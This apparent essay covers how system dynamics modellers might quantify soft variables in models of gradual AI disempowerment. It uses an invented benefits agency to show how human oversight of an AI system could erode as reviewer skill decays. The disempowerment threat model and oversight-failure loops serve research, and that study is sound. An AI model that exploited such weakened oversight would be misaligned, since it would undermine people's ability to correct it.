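# Measuring soft variables in models of AI disempowerment: human leverage, oversight capacity and institutional competence

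## Soft variables, stocks and the disempowerment claim

AI disempowerment is the loss of people's influence over the economy, the state and the other systems they live in, as artificial intelligence takes over work and decisions that used to be theirs. Researchers have begun to model how this could happen. Such a model needs a number for human influence, or at least a starting value and a rule for how it changes, but no statistical office publishes one. Official series cover unemployment, tax receipts and election turnout, but not the power of voters, workers or officials to change what a government does.

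So far modellers have mostly represented soft variables with symbols, without measuring them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write human agency as a quantity between 0 and 1 but warn that this is "not a calibrated scale". They also subtract society's capacity to control AI from the capability of AI, and concede that the subtraction is only shorthand because neither has an agreed measure. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, likewise start from the premise that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the erosion of human decision-making.

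System dynamics is a method for simulating how quantities build up and affect each other over time. It has dealt with soft variables like these since Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Industrial Dynamics* in 1961. Its practitioners still disagree about how far to go in quantifying them, but they share a vocabulary.

### Stocks, flows and feedback

*Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics* (Forrester, 2009) explains stocks and flows with the example of a person filling a glass at a tap. The water in the glass is a stock, a quantity that accumulates and persists until something flows in or out. The stream from the tap is a flow, the rate at which the stock fills, in millilitres per second. To use invented numbers, suppose the person wants 200 millilitres and sets the tap each second to deliver a quarter of what is still missing. The glass gains 50 millilitres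 in the first second, which leaves 150 to fill, so it gains 37.5 in the next second and 28.1 in the one after. After ten seconds it holds about 189 millilitres.

The water level guides the hand, the hand sets the flow, and the flow changes the level, forming a closed chain of causes called a feedback loop. A causal loop diagram shows this chain without equations. Each arrow is marked plus if the effect moves in the same direction as the cause and minus if it moves in the opposite direction. More water means a smaller gap to the mark (minus), a larger gap means a stronger flow (plus), and a stronger flow means more water (plus). A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, so it counteracts any change and, in this case, steers the water towards its mark. If the number is even or zero, the loop is reinforcing and amplifies any change, as when interest adds to a debt and the larger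 debt attracts more interest.

If the person instead reacts to the level as it was two seconds earlier, the arrows and their signs stay the same. But for the first three seconds the person still responds to an empty glass, adding 50 millilitres each second, and the water stops at about 228 millilitres, well over the mark. Nobody could read this overshoot off the drawing. Finding it takes a simulation, which here means repeating one small calculation for every second.

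People are bad at working out in their heads how a stock changes from its flows. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) describes a test in which Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney showed MIT graduate students a graph of water entering and leaving a bathtub and asked them to sketch the amount in the tub. Only 36 per cent got it right, under generous marking. Many of the wrong sketches copied the shape of the flow. In an easier task with people walking in and out of a department store, 94 per cent could tell when the most people entered and left, but only 42 per cent could tell when the store was fullest, which is where the two curves cross. It would be easy to make the same mistake about human influence and think it is recovering because each year's loss is smaller than the last, when it is still falling.

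Models with more feedback loops produce larger surprises. Forrester recalls that when he added a free and perfectly effective job-training scheme to his model of a city, unemployment in the model rose. Firms stopped training people themselves, which cancelled about half of the scheme's effect. Nearly another half was lost because there was not enough skilled work for the extra skilled workers, and some fell back out of the skilled workforce. The scheme's reputation also attracted unemployed people from elsewhere. One of the Boston figures who saw the result remarked that Detroit had the country's best training programme and its fastest-rising unemployment. This anecdote hardly tests the model, but it does show a simulation producing a result its builder had not expected.

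### Hard and soft variables

Modellers call quantities that have a unit, such as water, cash, staff and lines of code, hard variables. A soft variable, such as morale or trust, affects a system's behaviour but has no agreed unit or routine record. It can still be a stock. Forrester's examples of stocks include a group's frustration and a person's reputation, which good actions build up and bad actions deplete.

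In The Systems Thinker's *Modeling “Soft” Variables*, the consultant Gregory Hennessy draws a loop that runs through employee morale. When profits fall, managers tighten controls, which lowers morale. Productivity and quality then drop, and profits fall further. A model without morale omits this loop, so it would show a bad quarter when the firm is in a downward spiral.

Soft variables can become hard ones as measurement improves. Sterman points out that, within living memory, there were no national income accounts or methods for surveying political opinion, and that firms now routinely measure morale and customers' perceptions of quality. He thinks people can nearly always find a way to measure a concept once they see that it matters. This is less obviously true of a whole society's influence over its own institutions than of employee morale, which a firm can ask about in a survey.

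### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) sets out the version of the disempowerment claim that later papers keep returning to. In this version, no AI system has to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, and they define a system's alignment as the degree to which it satisfies what people want. Some of this alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. They argue that most of it comes from the systems' dependence on human labour and thought, which requires the systems to keep people fed, educated and more or less willing.

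Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of US output, and labour's share of that output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. People can buy things mainly because they can sell their work. If AI does the work instead, by default money no longer goes mainly to workers, and households lose the spending power by which they steer production. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less answerable to their citizens. In culture, even very harmful ideologies have needed living people to spread them, which limited the damage they could do. AI systems that create and pass on ideas themselves would remove that limit.

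Competition drives the change. A firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one system, such as the state, would fix the problems in another, such as the economy. If a government taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income, their economic problem eases, but they then rely on a state that no longer needs them.

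Much of this translates into reinforcing loops. When people expect AI to take over a task, they stop training for it, so human skill declines and handing the task to AI looks more sensible. Skill is the stock and training is its inflow. In another loop, a company's economic power gives it influence over policy, which increases its economic power. According to Kulveit and colleagues, at the end of the process people could no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and the loss might be irreversible.

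The separate mechanisms have some historical precedent, especially in rentier states, but the complete chain has none. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A forum essay, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions the initial premise that today's institutions are aligned enough for their corrective loops to work, and argues that if this premise is wrong, the rest of the argument needs to be reconsidered.

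That last objection is hard to answer without a measurement, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that they have trouble supplying one. For many of these systems, they write, "we lack external reference points to measure their degree of alignment". A thermometer can be calibrated against freezing and boiling water, but nobody has ever observed an economy that ran without people, so the low end of the scale has no reference point. They still suggest some things to track, such as AI's share of national output. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in everyday use of AI, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI on its own. If the output of those teams drifts away from human values and still wins in the market, human influence shrinks while people keep their jobs, so headcounts would not be enough to measure the loss.

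### An invented benefits agency

It is better to start measuring in a single organization than in a whole society. This example uses an invented public agency that decides benefit claims, and all its figures are illustrative. The agency's AI system makes 2,000 decisions a day. Twenty human reviewers each spend 6 hours a day on checks, a total of 120 hours, which would allow 3.6 minutes per decision if they checked every one. A five-seat panel hears appeals from claimants who think the agency got their case wrong.

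All of those are hard numbers. A model of whether people are losing their grip on the agency also needs four soft ones:

- **Human leverage:** how far people can change what the agency does, by deciding, choosing or withholding cooperation.
- **Oversight capacity:** how much of the AI's activity the reviewers can check and correct in a day, at a stated rate of error detection.
- **Institutional competence:** the agency's ability to decide claims to a stated standard, with the AI or without it, as the modeller specifies.
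- **Public trust:** how far claimants expect the agency to treat them correctly and fairly.

Two feedback loops oppose each other at the agency. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes overseers as part of a control loop in which they monitor the system, compare what they see with their goals, and override or halt it if necessary. Like the hand on the tap, this is a balancing loop, and it keeps errors down. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI erodes the cognitive capacities that reliable oversight requires. At the agency, the reviewers' skill would be a stock that grows with practice on difficult claims and shrinks with disuse. As their skill declines, reviewers miss more errors. Managers who see fewer reported errors may conclude that the AI has improved and give it more claims, which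 leaves the reviewers with even less practice. (The managers' response is part of the illustration and does not come from the paper.) Which loop is stronger depends on quantities that the agency does not record.

### Three separate uncertainties

Suppose a modeller writes "human leverage = 0.6" for the agency. The modeller may be unsure what leverage is, whether its value is 0.6, and how a change in it would affect everything else. More data will reduce only some of these uncertainties.

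Measuring leverage first requires defining it. Suppose the panel can overturn any single decision but cannot change the eligibility rules inside the AI system or have it switched off. People at the agency then have plenty of power over individual cases but may have next to none over how the agency decides, and no survey can settle which kind of power "leverage" should mean. The research literature has not settled its definitions either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that "clearly defines" gradual disempowerment, even within the narrower field of military AI. In their January 2025 abstract, Kulveit and colleagues wrote of implicit alignment with "human interests", but in the version they presented at a machine learning conference that July, *Position* (2025), the phrase became "human preferences". People sometimes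 prefer what is bad for them, so the two would need different measures. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* observes that people who have AI write all of their code are not necessarily disempowered by it. Likewise, a high delegation share, meaning the fraction of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, does not necessarily indicate lost influence, however exactly it is measured.

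Once the definition is fixed, the value still has to be estimated. Suppose that managers at the agency slip 100 wrong decisions into the reviewers' pile and the reviewers catch 70. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate then runs from about 61 to 79 per cent, and planting 400 errors would halve that range. Hennessy notes that soft variables bring extra error beyond this sampling error. A ruler marked in thirty-seconds of an inch is off by at most a sixty-fourth, whereas somebody measuring customer satisfaction has to invent the unit and then build the instrument, and may go wrong at either step. For instance, the planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and a bigger sample would not reveal this.

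A modeller may also be unsure how a soft variable affects other variables, even whether the effect is positive or negative. If trust in the agency falls, more claimants may appeal because they suspect a mistake, or fewer may appeal because they expect the panel to be no better. Hennessy argues that measurement error usually stays the same from one period to the next, while the error from leaving out a feedback loop compounds. That seems right for a wrong starting value, but a wrong rate compounds too. If a modeller overstates the reviewers' initial skill by 10 per cent and it then declines by a fixed percentage a month, the figure is still 10 per cent too high five years later. If the modeller assumes that skill declines by 2 per cent a month and the true rate is 3, the model shows 30 per cent of the original skill left after five years when the real figure is 16. Sterman thinks results usually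 depend far more on what a modeller includes, how finely the model divides it up and how it represents people's decisions than on the values of individual parameters. He adds that modellers rarely test for this.

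## Deciding whether to put numbers on a soft variable

A modeller who thinks the reviewers' skill matters but has no figure for it can leave it out of the model, draw it in a causal loop diagram and stop there, or estimate a value and simulate. Hardly anyone in system dynamics defends leaving such a variable out, but the field has been divided since the early 1980s over whether to stop at the diagram or simulate.

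### Forrester's zero-effect argument

In *Models*, the fourth chapter of *Industrial Dynamics*, Forrester argued for estimating unmeasured variables. Leaving a variable out, he wrote, amounts to giving it zero effect, "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". He was answering people who thought a model had to wait for data. In practice, he said, they left out the "intangible" influences on decisions because nobody had measured them.

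Leaving a variable out of a model assumes that it has no effect, which is different from setting it to zero. Suppose a model of the benefits agency calculates the errors that reviewers catch by multiplying their hours by their skill. If skill were set to zero, they would catch no errors. Leaving skill out assumes instead that they are as skilled after five years of approving the AI's decisions as they were on the first day, which few people who have worked in such an office would believe.

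Forrester also separated precision, which is how specific a statement is, from accuracy, which is how well it matches the world. Writing an equation forces the modeller to be precise but doesn't make the model more accurate. He thought the precision was still useful, because it often shows people that their assumptions about the parts of a system can't produce the result they expected from the whole. For each guessed number, he recommended finding the range in which the true value almost certainly lies and checking how the model behaves across it. Often the behaviour barely changes, so a better estimate would be wasted effort. If the behaviour does change, the modeller can measure the value properly, keep it within a safe range, or redesign the system so that the value matters less.

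The zero-effect argument has limits, because zero can be wrong and still be closer to the truth than a guess. If reviewers lose 0.5 per cent of their skill a month, a model that omits the loss is off by half a percentage point a month, while one that sets it at 3 per cent is off by two and a half. A guess with the wrong sign can mislead even more. Forrester's range addresses much of this problem if the modeller makes it wide enough.

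More importantly, the argument applies only to simulations, where a missing variable cannot influence the result. A causal loop diagram can include the effect of skill on errors caught with an arrow, without assigning the effect zero or any other value. So Forrester's argument is a good reason to include soft variables, but it doesn't show that a modeller has to go beyond the diagram and put numbers on them.

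### The case for stopping at a diagram

In the conference keynote *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics*, Coyle (1999) questions how far simulation should go, after building simulations himself for about thirty years. He returns to a 1983 paper he wrote with Eric Wolstenholme, which used the nomads of the Sahel as its example. Coyle and Wolstenholme were so unsure of the parameter values that they doubted a simulation would be worth much, but they thought a disciplined description of the system was useful in itself.

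Coyle's best example is a hospital ward for older people with fairly mild psychiatric disorders. Patients stay briefly, go home and often have to return. A longer stay delays the next relapse up to a point, but beyond it patients become institutionalised and return sooner. In Coyle's diagram, the arrow from length of stay to time at home therefore changes sign. Four arrows in the diagram do this, and Coyle thought it hardly possible to find out where. The diagram still drew attention to a practical problem. The hospital doctors could see their own waiting list, but not the informal one in the minds of family doctors, who knew which patients would soon need a bed. Coyle suggested a committee to review both lists every quarter and adjust the length of treatment. He doesn't report whether any hospital tried this.

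Coyle also argued that numbers can make an analysis worse. A modeller who multiplies a firm's orders by a factor for customer satisfaction assumes that satisfaction drives orders, and must also assume the shape of that relationship. The errors compound when a model multiplies several such factors. Some soft variables have no obvious scale. Coyle asked, for example, what half a plan would be. Clients may still believe they are getting precise answers.

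Coyle took his term for the danger, "plausible nonsense", from Conrad Nuthmann, whose own objection was more technical. Nuthmann (1994), in *Using human judgment in system dynamics models of social systems*, distinguishes judgments that only put things in order from judgments that support arithmetic. Suppose a supervisor at the agency rates reviewers' skill as low, medium or high. One reviewer is rated low in January and high in February, and another is rated medium in both months. If the ratings count as 1, 2 and 3, both reviewers average 2. If they count as 1, 2 and 10, the first reviewer averages 5.5 and the second still averages 2. Both scorings preserve the supervisor's order, and the ratings give no reason to prefer one over the other. Nuthmann concludes that modellers should assume they have only an order unless they have specific evidence that the judgments can be added, multiplied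 or averaged.

Many soft variables would fail that strict standard. It is less of an obstacle where the modeller can replace the rating with a count, such as the share of planted errors that a reviewer catches. By the same standard, the uncalibrated 0-to-1 scale for human agency in Sienicki and Sienicki's 2026 paper could be used to rank levels of agency, but not to measure the differences between them.

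A diagram without numbers can also be wrong. Somebody who draws a causal loop diagram to show how an organisation works is making factual claims about it, and leaving out the numbers doesn't make those claims any more tentative. At a 2004 conference session recorded in the System Dynamics Society's *Working Ideas, Insights for Systems Modelling* (2004), John Morecroft of London Business School warned against treating "qualitative" and "soft" as the same thing. He described an executive from a commercial music station who sits in on a BBC World Service budget meeting and would scrap its short-wave transmitters and most of its 40-odd languages. Those cuts would be sensible for a music station, but the World Service exists to bring news to the whole world.

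### The Maya model

Coyle's main evidence against quantifying too much is a simulation of the collapse of Classic Maya civilisation in Central America in the ninth century. Hosler, Sabloff and Runge built it in 1977 to model one archaeological explanation, in which the ruling elite owed its prestige to monuments. When something threatened that prestige, the elite took labour from farming to build more. Food ran short, more people died, and the elite built still more monuments, perhaps to placate the gods. Coyle accepts that a diagram of this reinforcing loop explains how such a society could collapse.

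Coyle thought the simulation, which has only about 40 variables, was in some ways a masterpiece, but it needed numbers. The team set the normal lifespan at 25 years, which evidence from skeletons might support. They gave monuments a life of 1,000 years. Many are that old, but Coyle points out that a building can stand long after it has stopped serving its religious or political purpose. In the model, the elite also adjusts how much it builds over an "averaging time" of 75 years, or three assumed generations, like the person filling the glass, who sets the flow in proportion to the gap that remains. Coyle found "not a shred of evidence" for the 75 years.

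In the simulation, population and monuments grow steadily from AD 450, and building surges around 700. By 800 there are about 3 million Maya, with an average age of 13. About 3 million people then die within ten years, and after about 820 the population is effectively zero. In the archaeological record, by contrast, the last few carved monuments date from 889, and there is little evidence that ordinary people died out suddenly. Millions of their descendants live in Guatemala today.

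Coyle concludes that the analysis should have stopped at the diagram, which is a fair criticism of anyone who would rely on the simulated dates. But the example also supports running a simulation. The archaeological theory didn't specify whether the commoners starved while building monuments or did something else. A diagram can leave that open, but a simulation requires an assumption, and in this one everybody died. On Coyle's description, the simulated commoners apparently couldn't leave or refuse to work, so they had no human leverage. If so, the absurd result revealed a gap in the theory that the diagram had not. Coyle doesn't report rerunning the model with a different averaging time, such as 25 or 150 years, so it is unclear how much the 75-year figure contributed to the extinction.

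### The case for simulating anyway

Coyle (2000) asked whether some situations are too uncertain for a simulation to add anything to a diagram. Luna-Reyes and Andersen, in *Collecting and Analyzing Qualitative Data*, summarise his worry that simulation results could be misleading or at least very fragile. Homer and Oliva replied in *Maps and models in system dynamics* (2001) that simulation "nearly always adds value", even when the modeller is very unsure about the data and the soft relationships. They argue that people can test a simulation formally and use it to work out what behaviour follows from their assumptions, which they can rarely do reliably with a diagram. If the uncertainty is too great for a firm conclusion, the simulation can still show which missing information would make one possible.

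The bathtub and department-store experiments support part of this, because they show that people should leave the arithmetic to a computer when they know the flows. But the students in them had exact figures for every minute. The experiments didn't compare a computer working from guesses with a person reading a diagram, which is the comparison that matters for Coyle's argument.

Coyle (2001), in *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, says that the two sides largely agree. He accepts that quantification may be valuable in many cases but doubts that it is always value for money. When a model contains several poorly understood soft relationships, he thinks the risks of quantifying them probably outweigh any benefit. He also notes that both positions rest mostly on personal experience and anecdote, which seems the most important point in the exchange. The closest thing to data in his earlier keynote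 came from a consulting firm, whose figures suggested that quantitative models usually give more insight than qualitative ones, though the firm stressed that the consultants gained these insights, not the clients.

Sterman goes further than Homer and Oliva in arguing that simulation is essential even when the only purpose is insight. He argues that experiments on most important issues are too slow, too expensive or unethical, so simulation may be the only way to find out what one's assumptions imply. He says that leaving out an important variable for lack of data is less scientific than using one's best judgment. He is equally critical of modellers who use this argument as an excuse to ignore the numerical data that do exist.

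Sterman sees a missing figure as a reason to start measuring. People measure what they care about, and the measurements then shape what they think is important, so a quantity that nobody records tends to stay unrecorded. His examples include firms that confuse their spending on training with the skills of their employees. The invented agency could easily make the same mistake. It counts 2,000 decisions a day but doesn't track its reviewers' skill, so managers will notice a fall in output long before they notice a fall in skill. This is a good argument for recording skill, but it doesn't help modelers choose a value until the records exist.

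### Common ground

Everyone in this dispute starts with a diagram, and nobody claims that a diagram makes a complex system's behaviour easy to predict. They disagree about whether advocates of diagrams ever claimed this. Coyle says they never did, while Homer recalls that Wolstenholme and others thought one might infer dynamics from a diagram. Wolstenholme's own account partly supports both. In *Qualitative v. Quantitative Modelling*, Wolstenholme (1998) lists help with inferring behaviour among the strengths of diagrams, but admits that even trained people find this very difficult for the simplest feedback structures. He adds that anyone using a diagram still has to consider the strength of its loops, at least to an order of magnitude.

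There is some middle ground between diagrams and simulations. Smith (2000), in *Qualitative Systems Dynamics*, adds formal constraints to causal loop diagrams (called influence diagrams in Britain) and can then, in limited situations, predict whether a system is stable without converting the diagram to stocks and flows.

Both sides also accept that cost matters. Homer and Oliva recommend simulation when the stakes are significant and time and budget permit, and Sterman agrees that modellers must keep asking whether more modelling is worth the money. Language models can now draft a diagram and a running simulation from a written description within minutes, but finding evidence for the values in the simulation's equations takes as much work as before.

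About twenty years after the exchange, Homer proposed a compromise in the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*. He borrows a rating system from biomedical research:

- **A:** strong evidence for the structure, from experts and focused studies of cause and effect, and strong evidence for the behaviour, from comparing the model's output with historical records. People must also be able to test the model reliably.
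- **B:** strong evidence for either the structure or the behaviour, but not both.
- **C:** strong evidence for neither.

A diagram can reach B at best, because nobody can test it formally. But Homer also wants advocates of simulation to admit that a model without enough evidence may be no more reliable than a well-developed diagram, which concedes much of what Coyle asked for. By Homer's rules, even an excellent simulation of complete disempowerment would get a B, because the full chain of events has never happened and so there are no historical records to compare with the model's output.

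Researchers still disagree about how to define system dynamics. Fiddaman, Musango and colleagues (2024), in *Commentaries on "what is (quantitative) system dynamics modeling?"*, respond to an article by Naugle and others that treats system dynamics as quantitative from the outset. A modeller at the agency needs to know only whether numbers would help with the question at hand, and can leave the definition unsettled.

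### A test for when to quantify

*Tell me 'Why' or 'How'*, a conference paper, bases the choice between qualitative and quantitative modelling on the question a project sets out to answer. That is a sensible place to start, and the arguments above suggest two conditions that should both hold before a project goes beyond a diagram.

1. **The question turns on relative strengths or timing.** The signs in a diagram don't show which of two opposing influences is stronger, or how soon something will happen.
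2. **A plausible range of values could change the decision.** The modeller asks people who know the system for the lowest and highest values they would defend, works out the result for each, and checks whether the organisation would act differently.

The second condition adapts Forrester's advice about ranges by testing whether the decision changes, rather than the model's behaviour. The modeller therefore has to try rough numbers before deciding whether to quantify the variable more carefully. If the decision stays the same across the range, a better estimate isn't worth the effort. With several soft variables, the modeller should also test combinations of their high and low values, because two uncertainties that don't change the decision separately may change it together. Five variables give 32 combinations, so Coyle was right to worry about models with many soft relationships.

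Sometimes nobody can defend any range for a soft variable, or the range includes both positive and negative effects. A rough calculation may then show that the decision depends on something nobody knows, which is useful to learn, as Homer and Oliva say. But the modeller shouldn't then pick a value in the middle and present the result as a forecast.

### Two questions about the agency

Suppose the invented agency is considering having its reviewers spend a tenth of their hours deciding claims without the AI. This practice would keep up their skill, and so their detection rate, but leave less time for checking. A diagram can show both effects but not which is larger, so the question meets the first condition.

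Suppose also that the reviewers now check all 2,000 decisions and catch 70 per cent of the errors. With practice, they check only 1,800 decisions but keep their detection rate, so they catch 63 per cent of all errors. Without practice, they check every decision, but their detection rate shrinks by a fixed percentage each month. Experienced staff will say only that this loss is between 0.5 and 3 per cent.

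| Planning period | Monthly loss without practice | Average share of errors caught without practice | With practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.5% | 68% | 63% |
| One year | 3% | 58% | 63% |
| Five years | 0.5% | 60% | 63% |
| Five years | 3% | 32% | 63% |

If the agency is going to replace the whole system after a year, practice is worthwhile only if the rate of loss is above about 1.6 per cent a month. The range includes rates above and below that figure, so the question also meets the second condition. The agency only needs to find out which side of the figure the rate is on, which is much easier than finding the exact rate.

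If the agency is planning for five years, practice comes out ahead at both ends of the range, though only narrowly at the low end. On these assumptions it could start the practice sessions without measuring the rate of loss first. (The assumption that a tenth of the hours is enough to preserve skill is soft as well, and would need a range of its own.)

The other question is whether the agency should give its appeals panel, which can only overturn single decisions, a way to correct the eligibility rules inside the AI system. Suppose the panel overturns 40 decisions because of the same faulty rule. Those 40 claimants get their money, but the next claimant with the same circumstances gets the same wrong decision. The diagram has no arrow from the panel's rulings to the rules, so the loop that should correct the AI doesn't exist.

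This question fails both conditions because it concerns a missing connection, not strengths or timing. The agency would have the same reason to add the connection whether a modeller scored the panel's leverage at 0.3 or 0.6. Similarly, the doctors at Coyle's hospital needed to hear about the second waiting list whatever its length. Once the agency has decided to connect the panel to the rules, it will have to choose how quickly the rules should respond to rulings, which is a question about timing that would be worth simulating. If the rules change after every appeal, they may swing back and forth, but if they change once a year, the same mistake will affect many more people.

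## Giving a soft variable a unit, a scale and a reference point

Suppose the modeller at the invented agency goes ahead with a simulation and enters "staff competence = 0.7". The software will run with that figure, but nobody could say whether it is right. To make it checkable, the modeller has to do five things:

1. Say whose property it is and what it covers. Competence may belong to each reviewer or to the whole office, and may extend to all claims or only to simple ones.
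2. Decide whether it is a stock, by asking whether it would persist if all activity stopped.
3. Name what fills it and what drains it.
4. Choose a unit or, failing that, a reference point at which the variable equals 1 or 100.
5. Say what observation would show the value to be wrong.

The stock test is easy to apply at the agency. The flow of decisions stops when the office closes on Friday, but the reviewers still know the rules on Monday, so their competence is a stock. The number of waiting claims per reviewer is neither a stock nor a flow, because the model can calculate it at any time from the current claims and staff. The test is harder to apply to the media's interest in a riot, which Hayward, Jeffs and colleagues (2014) modelled in *Model Building with Soft Variables*. They made it a stock because editors and their audience remember yesterday's story, even though the hourly or daily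 reports suggest a flow.

### Four kinds of scale

Choosing a unit is harder, because numbers that look alike can carry different amounts of information. Stevens wrote *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) in reply to a British committee whose 19 members had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, without getting any closer to agreement. He proposed that measurement means assigning numerals according to a rule, and that the rule determines which arithmetic makes sense.

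| Scale | What the numbers record | Example from Stevens | Arithmetic it permits, besides that in the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Football players' numbers | Counting cases, finding the most common value |
| Ordinal | Order | Hardness of minerals | Medians and percentiles |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Temperature in Celsius | Differences, means and standard deviations |
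| Ratio | All of these, from a true zero | Length, or a count of eggs | Ratios and percentage changes |

The table is based on the idea that a conclusion shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) uses the example of length, which can be recorded equally well in inches or centimetres. A plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. With temperature, the ratio changes between Celsius and Fahrenheit. 20 degrees Celsius is twice the reading of 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

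Stevens ends by saying that we can identify a scale's type by asking which changes to all its values would leave them just as useful. If adding a constant does no harm, the scale isn't a ratio scale, and if squaring the values does no harm either, it isn't even an interval scale.

Statisticians have mostly refused to let these categories dictate their methods. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) retells a 1953 joke by Frederic Lord about a professor accused of selling first-year students unusually low football numbers. The professor protests that the numbers are only labels, but a statistician averages them anyway, which is a sensible way to test the accusation. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data is often fruitful.

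This is a good defence of approximate methods in data analysis, where analysts can check a result against experience. It is weaker for a simulation, which repeats the same doubtful multiplication at every step and feeds each result into the next.

### Why a survey answer can't drain

Suppose the agency asks its reviewers how well they could decide claims without the AI, from 1 for "badly" to 5 for "very well". Multiplying each reviewer's hours by their answer would be a mistake, because a reviewer who answers 4 isn't necessarily twice as competent as one who answers 2. If the form had numbered the same five boxes from 0 to 4, the same two reviewers would have scored 3 and 1, and the first would look three times as competent.

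The same problem arises if the modeller treats the average answer as a stock that loses 2 per cent a month. Starting from 4, it falls to 3.14 after a year. If the boxes are numbered from 0 to 4 instead, the same staff start at 3 and fall to 2.35, which is 3.35 on the original form. The two results differ only because the boxes are numbered differently. After 69 months, the average on the original form drops below 1, the lowest possible answer.

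A percentage loss is only meaningful on a scale with a true zero, which a survey like this doesn't have. The agency can still use the survey to see whether confidence is rising or falling. It could also give the reviewers a test and find the typical score for each survey answer, but then the test would be the measurement.

### Half a plan

A scale from 0 to 1 may be no safer, even though it appears to have a real zero and a real maximum. Coyle raised the question of half a plan when writing about a British utility company that was spending heavily on contingency plans for the Year 2000 computer bug. A score of 0.5 for the company's ability to carry out its plans could mean either that it can carry out half of them, with no indication of which half, or that it can half carry out every plan.

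Suppose the agency has ten plans for working without its AI system, each covering a tenth of its claims. If five plans are complete, half the claimants get a decision during an outage. If all ten are half complete, with temporary staff hired but no passwords issued, nobody does. A better variable than plan completion would be the number of claims the agency decides correctly on a day when managers switch the AI off as a drill. This variable has a unit and a true zero, and it is clear what half of it means.

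Hayward and colleagues answer Coyle differently. In their riot model, 0.5 means a variable has half the effect it would have at its maximum, so media interest of 0.5 doesn't mean the riot fills half the newspaper. This defines the number, but checking a value requires knowing what the maximum effect looks like. In the model, media interest can't settle above about 0.88, even when the riot influences it as strongly as possible, because at that level interest fades as fast as it builds.

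### Pseudo-algebra

Soft variables cause more trouble when a modeller combines them in an equation. McLucas (2003), in *Incorporating Soft Variables Into System Dynamics Models*, complains of "pseudo-algebraic expressions", which modellers contrive to make a model behave as they intend. His example comes from a peer-reviewed system dynamics conference paper, which described a simulator used to train managers. The simulator had about 60 variables, some 20 of them soft. One of its equations set an organisation's performance equal to its people's qualifications times their motivation.

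McLucas thought the abuse of mathematics here was self-evident. He described the scale for qualifications as nominal, and values on a nominal scale, such as a law diploma, can't be multiplied. The modeller could count courses instead, but the equation would then imply that someone with ten courses performs twice as well as an equally motivated colleague with five. It would also need a true zero for motivation. Trainees are unlikely to question any of this, since they never see the equations.

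Checking units catches some of these mistakes, because both sides of an equation must have the same units. At the agency, errors caught per day equal errors checked per day times the share that reviewers catch. The share has no unit, so both sides are in errors per day. Courses times motivation points would give "course-points", which is not a unit of performance.

Modellers usually get round this by normalisation, dividing a variable by its maximum or its reference value so that the unit cancels. McLucas gives the example of a city of 300,000 people with one cocaine user per thousand. Allowing for 10 per cent growth, the modeller expects at most 330 users and sets that number to 1. But normalisation can prevent the units check from catching a bad equation. If the modeller divides qualifications and motivation by their maximum values, their product has no unit and neither does performance,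 so the equation passes the check even though the multiplication is as much a guess as before.

Hayward and colleagues list four ways to combine two variables that run from 0 to 1. The results below use invented values of 0.8 for qualifications and 0.2 for motivation.

| Rule | Formula | Performance | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | xy | 0.16 | Without either one, there is no performance |
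| Geometric mean | √(xy) | 0.40 | The same, but a low value does less damage |
| Arithmetic mean | (x + y) / 2 | 0.50 | More of one makes up for less of the other |
| Logical "or" | x + y − xy | 0.84 | Either one is enough by itself |

Hayward and colleagues call the square root of xy a harmonic average, but it is the geometric mean. Coyle also raises the possibility that the worst factor determines the result, which would give 0.2. He had seen models that multiplied as many as ten factors. Ten factors of 0.5 have a product of about 0.001, which is roughly 500 times too small if the worst factor determines the result.

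McLucas prefers to combine influences by adding them. In his method, people who know the system estimate a curve for each causal arrow, showing how strongly one variable influences another on a scale from 0 to 1. The modeller multiplies each influence by a weight for its importance and adds up the results. The weights on the arrows into a variable must sum to 1. He calls this rule "a convenient device for which no detailed justification is offered", except that it avoids computational irregularities. He leaves to future research the larger questions of whether influences add up at all and what the resulting values mean.

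If the two weights are equal and both curves are straight lines, his rule gives half the maximum performance for a fully qualified person with no motivation. Multiplying the two factors would give zero, and half isn't obviously better. A modeller has to defend whichever rule they choose as a claim about how people work, ideally with cases where one factor was very low.

### The riot model

Hayward and colleagues tried their procedure on the 1965 riot in Los Angeles. They started from a 1978 model by Burbeck, Raine and Stark, which treats a riot like an epidemic. In it, rioters recruit sympathisers by word of mouth and leave when they get tired or the police arrest them. There was no direct record of how many people were rioting at any time, but police, fire and civil defence records showed how many incidents people reported each hour. The 1978 model reproduced the rise and fall of those reports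 over about five days.

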